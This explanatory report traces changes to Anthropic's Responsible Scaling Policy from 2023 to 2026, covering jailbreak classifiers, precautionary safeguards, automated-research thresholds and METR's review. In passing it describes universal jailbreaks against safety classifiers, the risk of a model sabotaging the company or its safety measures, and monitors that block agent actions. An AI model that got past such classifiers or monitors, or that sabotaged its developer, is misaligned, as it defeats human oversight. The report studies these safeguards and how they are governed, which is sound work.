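Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It argued that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining them one level at a time would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025.

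In version 2.1, Anthropic delivered some of what it had promised by describing two abilities that it expected to require at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. A model would reach CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic left the details of the ASL-4 standards for a later update. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company had never clearly defined those standards by the time it removed them from the policy in February 2026.

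When Anthropic reached ASL-3, it therefore knew roughly which findings would come next, but not what they would require it to do. Staff could tell only that meeting the requirements would be very expensive.

### Ruling out AI R&D-4

Version 2.1 also introduced a lower threshold for automated research, AI R&D-4. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. In version 2.2, Anthropic defined the far more demanding AI R&D-5 as progress in one year equal to two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year at that pace, so AI R&D-5 meant roughly a thousandfold increase in one year.

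Crossing AI R&D-4 triggered relatively light obligations. Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, which it had already introduced, and an "affirmative case". This was a written argument that identified the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend and explained how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. But once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would also have to show that the model was far enough from AI R&D-5, which triggered much heavier obligations.

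Anthropic could rule out both thresholds for weaker models simply by showing that a model couldn't perform a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do such tasks, Anthropic had to judge whether it could do a junior researcher's whole job, which no set of short exercises can settle. Anthropic's own researchers knew that job best, but they worked for the company that would face further obligations if the answer was yes.

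On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had given a similar warning about the previous model, Opus 4.5. When it launched Opus 4.5, it also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports cover the danger that a model might work against the company's interests or its safety measures. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 with the February statement.

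Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. A strict reader could argue that if the evidence that models were below the threshold kept getting weaker, the company should at some point have treated them as having crossed it. The rule didn't say how confident Anthropic had to be, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for applying it. They could therefore publicly acknowledge growing doubt and still conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, without plainly breaking the policy.

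But the negative determination probably saved Anthropic little work. A sabotage risk report covers much of the same ground as an affirmative case, so the company did a large part of what AI R&D-4 required without finding that the threshold had been reached. If it had wanted to avoid that work, it probably would not have volunteered for the report. It did avoid a formal duty to show that the risks were acceptable, and the need to defend a distinction between its models and AI R&D-5.

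Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4. Version 3.0 has a single threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5 in the same way. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to producing an affirmative case, although it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold.

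Anthropic dropped the threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models fell below it, so the timing invites suspicion. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, long before the company released either model. Version 3.0 also kept some of the substance of the old requirement. Anthropic added a category for models with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, and committed to describing their abilities and tendencies in its new Risk Reports. The public documents don't show whether the trouble with Opus 4.6 affected the final wording.

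### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with its policy as his main task. He published a long personal explanation of version 3.0 the day it was released.

Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked well when its demands were difficult but achievable. The prospect of reaching ASL-3 gave many departments a common goal of stopping users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. They had to build filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, and make sure that partners who sold the models used them too. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved such strong protection without the policy. This is evidence that a burdensome obligation can speed up preparation as well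 as discourage the finding that triggers it.

ASL-4 had the opposite effect. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff could either try measures that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

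People at Anthropic knew that declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could do the company extreme damage, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little in return. He described enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

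A pause of this kind would make c very large in the worked example of postponement. Karnofsky also believed that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little for safety, so even an employee who cared greatly about the danger might think that avoiding one would do little harm.

Karnofsky's account is valuable testimony because he worked directly on the policy and was describing something unflattering about his own employer. But he also led the change to the policy, and the case for that change was stronger if the old rules had distorted the company's judgement, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure.

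His assurance that the calls were reasonable deserves less weight, since he published no internal records that would let others check it. He also didn't describe anyone postponing a test. He described pressure on the determinations, and he named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 rather than AI R&D-4, the threshold that Anthropic was publicly struggling to rule out. His account is good evidence that the incentive existed and that people inside the company felt it, but it doesn't show that they acted on it.

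### The end of the promise to pause

The most disputed change in version 3.0 is that it removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

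Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies do, but made protection against theft by states an industry-wide recommendation. It also replaced the old testing schedule with Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

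Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that meets the new threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.

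These promises also depend on a finding, which is now partly about other companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. A company that would rather not pause can leave that question unanswered too, and version 3.0 doesn't require it to assume the worst when the evidence about its rivals is unclear.

Another reason Karnofsky gave for dropping the general promise was that a developer may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that if the company paused during such a period, outsiders would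 dismiss it as alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He thought a pause could be right in some future circumstances but doubted that anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

The argument is strongest against a pause meant to alarm governments into acting, and weaker against one meant to keep a company's own model from causing harm, which was the purpose stated in version 1.0. A model that might be dangerous doesn't become safer because the evidence is disputed. To justify going ahead, Anthropic also has to believe that its rivals would soon create the same danger anyway, or that its continued presence at the frontier does enough good to compensate. The company believes this, but it also profits from that judgement.

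Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity and not for GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could leave its promise to pause in place and honour it, but fall behind. It could leave the promise in place and use an exception that let it continue if competitors had weaker safeguards, but it would then have a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit a constraint than to retain a promise it wouldn't honour.

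Williams and Freund still saw serious drawbacks to dropping the promise. Without it, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so would attract less scrutiny. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and reporting that the risk is too high while defending the release won't have the same effect. Other developers might weaken their own promises without adding any of the new reporting. Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have bound itself to more, for instance by guaranteeing minimum staff or funding for its safety goals, or by requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. They argued that if Anthropic considers regulation the only real solution, it should campaign harder for it.

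Other critics call the change a broken commitment. Some say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people relied on this in decisions such as where to work. They accept that the company would adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more. But they regard the promise to stop when safeguards fell behind as the purpose of the policy, and argue that a promise a company can withdraw once it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment.

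Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He replied that he had always expected fundamental revisions to such a new kind of policy, and that his earlier writing had discussed exceptions for when other developers rushed ahead. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

The text of version 1.0 supports the critics. In it, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. The conduct of others could justify an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, but few readers would have taken that to mean it might remove the central promise.

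The case is weaker for the later versions. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic warned that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. But the exception was easy to miss. Anthropic didn't mention it in the opening summary of version 2.1, where it still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

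When Anthropic withdrew the promise, it had not determined that any model required a pause, so it wasn't escaping a duty it had already acknowledged. But the early withdrawal removed a consequence that might have tempted the company to delay such a determination. Karnofsky preferred to act early because he thought that waiting until the last possible moment would send a much worse signal to other companies, and that this moment could come relatively soon.

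## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards applied before the threshold was confirmed

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a product with stronger safeguards before determining whether it had crossed the threshold that called for them. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A company trying to avoid unwelcome findings could have kept its old safeguards and asked for more tests, so these two cases are the strongest evidence against the view that developers simply delay such findings. But the safeguards were a fairly small burden for both companies, because they knew how to build them and could limit them to a few dangerous topics.

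### What ASL-3 protection involved

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 protection. Under this standard, deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and security measures must stop most attackers, such as criminal hackers and terrorist groups, from stealing its weights. The security measures needn't stop a state that targets the company specifically.

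According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. They are meant to defeat universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic worried less about single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, because someone building a weapon would need help with many steps over a long period. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and could exempt vetted organisations with legitimate needs.

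Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wants access to model weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy a large model without anyone noticing. Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security, and it reported that 5.2% did.

### What the tests found

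The threshold was CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In its system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule a threshold out from tests that can show a model has crossed it. Most of its tests were of the first kind. The second kind is harder to run and typically requires a trial with human participants.

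Anthropic did run one such trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, an improvement, or "uplift", of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

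| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8x or below | 2.53x |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, over five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, like the previous model |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
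| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |
| DNA designs that evade screening | At least one viable design that evades several screening methods | None |

Claude Opus 4 stayed below the lower line in the human trial but passed the upper line on one virology task. Anthropic took little reassurance from the trial result, which was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times, above the lower line. The upper line of 5 times was also too high for this trial, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's average.

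Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out ASL-3, though it could confidently rule out ASL-4.

Anthropic was less cautious about Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that it launched at the same time under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. Its uplift in the planning trial was only 1.7 times, but the participants had used an earlier, probably less capable version. Anthropic planned more testing and didn't expect it to change the ASL-2 determination.

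### Acting without a determination

Anthropic's policy already required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the evidence was unclear. In a footnote, Anthropic had anticipated a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. This was the case with Opus 4, so the company could activate ASL-3, release the model and determine later whether it had crossed the threshold, provided that it ruled out the need for ASL-4.

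Anthropic's launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, presents the early safeguards as a proactive decision that the policy allowed. The system card, however, lists ASL-3 safeguards as "required" for Opus 4. The system card's description fits the policy better, because it did not allow Anthropic to stay at ASL-2 once the company had failed to rule out the threshold. This rule therefore partly explains why Anthropic acted early.

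But Anthropic had also gone further than the rule required. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged to be below the threshold, it decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready and to start learning from real use. After that decision, postponing the tests on Opus 4 would not have postponed the safeguards.

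### OpenAI's "High" level

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. In OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and activate the associated safeguards.

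Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) describes some of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. The agent refuses prompts that might be intended to help make a bioweapon, and automated systems flag potentially unsafe requests for experts to review. An OpenAI employee said that releasing the model without such protection would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company wasn't certain it was dangerous. That is some evidence that fear of the harm itself influenced the decision to apply the safeguards.

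OpenAI had less direct evidence about novices than Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. However, the AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the system and tried to get dangerous help from it.

AI Lab Watch's review, *ChatGPT Agent*, reported that the system performed similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. If so, a jump in scores doesn't explain why OpenAI acted when it did. It may have given more weight to the agent's new tools, or the safeguards may have been ready by then. The review also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had the security controls that a High model needs, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove any claim to meet it.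 Outsiders could therefore verify the product's refusals much more easily than the protection of its weights.

Outsiders can easily mistake this kind of precaution for a finding. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said OpenAI had classified the agent as highly capable in biology, when OpenAI had only decided to treat it that way. OpenAI did the same with its next major model, and repeated in *GPT-5* that it lacked definitive evidence.

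### Why caution was affordable

Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 for months. In October 2024, it published plans for the classifiers, monitoring, vetting of trusted users and two-person approval that it later introduced. Before launching Opus 4, it had outsiders attack the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had built most of the safeguards by May 2025, when it was deciding whether to activate them.

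The drawbacks of running the protections were also limited. Anthropic's tests suggested that the classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing power. They would block some legitimate requests, but mainly from people working in a few areas of biology, and the company could exempt the most important of those users. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold.

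In the earlier worked example, running a dangerous model without safeguards costs the developer $7 million a month in expected harm and penalties, so waiting loses money if the safeguards cost less than that. Neither company has published the cost of its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether it was above or below the company's own break-even point. But a filter on a few topics costs far less than the training pause Anthropic could have faced if its ASL-3 security hadn't been ready.

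The same rule would have been much harder to follow one level higher. If Anthropic had failed to rule out CBRN-4, it would have needed ASL-4 protection, which it hadn't defined and, in Karnofsky's view, couldn't achieve soon without something close to a pause. Taking that precaution would have meant giving up much of the business for an unknown period.

The evidence against ASL-4 was also mixed. Opus 4 scored clearly below the lower line on four of six computational biology tasks, but many of its answers to the other two scored above it. Anthropic discounted some high scores because models could find the answers in published papers. It called its test of creative biology only weak evidence. A single outside expert spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help with new weapons, and found it about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was far from the threshold.

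Anthropic may well have been right to rule out ASL-4. Still, it treated a result just below one cutoff as too close to rule out ASL-3, and some results above another cutoff as compatible with confidently ruling out ASL-4. The scientific evidence could justify the difference, since helping a state's experts requires much more capability than helping a novice. But ruling out ASL-4 also spared the company a duty it didn't know how to meet, so that decision needed more independent scrutiny than the decision to activate ASL-3.

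### The insider footnote of 14 May

About a week before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the only attackers the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic could now meet the standard without protecting the weights from many of the employees best placed to steal them.

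Critics think Anthropic lowered the standard to fit the launch date. If the standard had still covered these insiders and Anthropic couldn't stop them, it might have had to hold the model back. Karnofsky's later account gives this view some support. He recalled that staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, and he thought that goal would have been unrealistic in the time available. He believed Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its new limits on outgoing data.

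Anthropic called the change a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. It said the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. In its view, employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automated research, the main concern was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

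The argument about numbers is only partly convincing. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but a single employee who published the weights could give everyone a model without safeguards at once. Anthropic might still have been right to spend its limited time on jailbreaks. It could have explained that choice while keeping the stricter standard and reporting that it had not met it.

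A company preparing to apply a standard for the first time has good reason to clarify it, so the timing doesn't prove the critics right. But if they are right, Anthropic avoided a delay by changing what the standard required. It still applied the other safeguards on time, and the published changelog let outsiders see what it had removed.

### Can the question stay open indefinitely?

A company could use precautionary activation to avoid ever determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. At the launch, Anthropic promised to continue evaluating Opus 4. The biology section of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for the next version of the model, has headings for tests to rule out ASL-4 and for "additional" automated ASL-3 tests, which suggests that the company had turned its attention to the next threshold. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky said that Anthropic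 still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. When it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic was still "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the lower of the company's newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A developer that has already applied the safeguards gains little by postponing a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. It would save money by showing that the model is below the threshold, so it has a reason to finish the tests if it expects that result. If it expects the model to be above the threshold, it has no reason to hide the result or to hurry the tests.

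The open question matters more when other duties depend on a formal finding. On launch day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for retreating from earlier promises. A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its original promise to define ASL-4 first, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Anthropic had already withdrawn that promise, so the answer no longer mattered. But where such a promise still holds, a developer could apply a threshold's safeguards and escape its other duties by not making a formal finding.

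Leaving the question open also makes safeguards easier to remove. A company that applied them as a precaution can say it never established that its model was dangerous, whereas a company that had made that finding would have to reverse it before returning to weaker protection.

However, it may have been impossible to establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, questioned whether tests like those on Opus 4 measured the real danger. Anthropic admitted that it didn't know how uplift in a written exercise translated to the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

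Laboratory trials come closer, but their results have been hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that laboratory inexperience might be a weaker barrier than many experts thought. Anthropic then continued to look for evidence by helping fund a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

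*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices. The two groups had similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. Only 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the full series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Karnofsky didn't name the controlled trial he had in mind, and it may have been a different one.

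The result is evidence that models of that generation couldn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still be dangerous. If the groups were about equal in size, only about four people finished in one and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with AI help doing anything from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. An increase that large would matter a great deal if many people tried.

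The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared. A developer that waited for such a trial before applying safeguards would leave each new model unprotected for months, and might replace the model before it could use the results to make a determination.

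## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in 2026

When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, its policy required it to act as if the model had. By mid-2026 the company was similarly unsure about automated AI research, because its models were speeding up work on their successors and might have doubled the pace of progress. This time the policy required nothing extra until Anthropic determined that the pace had doubled. In August Anthropic reported that it hadn't. In November METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold.

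### What counts as a crossing

Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The old AI R&D-4 threshold concerned the job of a single entry-level researcher.

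The other way to meet the threshold is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than hiring, computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress if it continued.

To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best it has managed without such help over at least three generations of models. Version 3.0 of the policy used the average pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The new baseline is closer to how the company works now, but it is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving today without its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),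 published in August, lists the updated threshold first among the changes to the policy since the previous report in February.

If Anthropic finds that it has reached the threshold, it plans to pursue unconventional security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search those logs for threats. These plans draw on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. Two other consequences are more binding. Anthropic must get an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Its remaining promise to delay development when it has a clear lead applies only to models that have crossed the threshold.

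### Why a doubling shows up late

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give

3 × 3 = 9

so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

A doubling in the rate of progress is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress in the first weeks. The table assumes the rate doubles overnight and then stays constant.

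| Months since the doubling | Growth at the usual rate | Growth at the doubled rate | Average pace over the past year, compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.08x |
| 3 | 1.7x | 3x | 1.25x |
| 6 | 3x | 9x | 1.5x |
| 12 | 9x | 81x | 2x |

If testers can estimate a model's effective scale only to within a factor of two, it would take nearly four months to distinguish a doubled pace of progress from the usual one. A company that judged its pace by the past twelve months would see an increase of only half after six months, and would not see the full doubling for a year. In practice the evidence is less smooth because it arrives one model at a time. A single strong model could be the start of a steeper trend or a one-off jump, and it takes several more models to tell which.

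Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. It therefore can't settle the question by asking its staff how much faster they work.

So even an honest company would probably confirm a doubling months after it began. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*. Anthropic's internal forecasts of how its future models will perform could justify a finding of a doubling well before the benchmark trend did.

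### Two clocks that wait for a decision

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that date was 15 July for the August report, and Anthropic published on 14 August, the last day allowed. The next report is due by 14 February 2027. A model that Anthropic's staff began using on 16 July could wait seven months before appearing in a regular report.

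A second clock is meant to close that gap. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from automated research, or from working against the company, that significantly exceed those of any model it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days run from the determination and not from the day staff started using the model. If the company takes *d* days to decide, the analysis is due

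d + 30

days after internal use begins. A decision on the first day leads to publication within a month, and a decision after three months leads to publication within four. The policy puts no limit on *d*.

The regular report is a weak backstop. It must cover every publicly deployed model, but it has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has already determined that the model poses significantly greater risks, or if the company is using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. How a model is used is easier to observe than how much risk it poses, but the condition about autonomous research probably didn't apply in 2026, when people still directed most of the research. An internal model that had doubled the pace of research by assisting those people could stay out of both kinds of publication until Anthropic decided that it mattered.

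The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each Risk Report, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy. They face some internal scrutiny, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches. About once a year, an outside firm will also check whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The firm could check whether an analysis appeared within 30 days of a determination, but Anthropic limits the review to procedure, so the firm probably wouldn't consider whether the determination should have come sooner.

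### The August finding

The 186-page August report covered Model 2, which the public couldn't use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the model as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but didn't believe it was yet moving twice as fast.

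Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Such tests could once easily show that a model was below the threshold. Without them, Anthropic had to rely on estimates of how fast its own research was moving.

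Anthropic had already had trouble with evidence of that kind. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this type, but found that Anthropic hadn't shown this. The company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it. METR agreed with the rating only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The miscounted answer favoured Anthropic, but one error in a small survey is weak evidence that the company intended it.

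By August Anthropic was addressing acceleration directly, and the dispute was now over how close it was to a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Markus Brinsa (2026), a consultant who writes about AI, used METR's published account to compare the public and private versions of the August report. He reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." In the public version, Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

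Under the policy's illustrative figures, an acceleration of 1.97 means 76-fold growth in a year, and an acceleration of 2 means 81-fold growth. No available measurement can distinguish between these rates. Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than its own analysts had given, though its statement may have fairly summarized its best guess.

Under the rule that applied to Opus 4 in 2025, that uncertainty would have required precautions, because an analyst who thinks a crossing is plausible can't rule it out. Version 3.4 reverses the burden of proof by counting the threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is, so the same evidence required no precautions in August 2026.

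### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. It grades each part of the company's AI research from AL0, where AI plays no role, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the work was at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area where it was fully autonomous.

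The index bears mostly on the first way of reaching the threshold, replacing the whole research staff, and on that test Anthropic was clearly some distance away. It says less about the rate of progress. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then move

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace by this route alone, Claude would have to take over half the work. A doubling in August would therefore have had to come largely from helping with work that people still led.

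Anthropic wants other companies to publish comparable figures at regular intervals. A measure published on a fixed schedule is harder to postpone than a decision about whether a threshold has been met. But this measure still depends on the company's own grading, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

Anthropic also released figures on how it supervises these systems. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked each action before it took effect. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked over 20,000 of them, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers. This resembles the comprehensive monitoring Anthropic plans to have in place at the threshold. The company was already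 paying for much of it, so a positive finding would have added less to its costs than the list of planned safeguards implies.

### METR's eleven weeks

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its four researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and the company's forecasts for a future model. They interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, but METR got most of what it asked for, more than it had expected. The researchers didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's scores.

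METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time."

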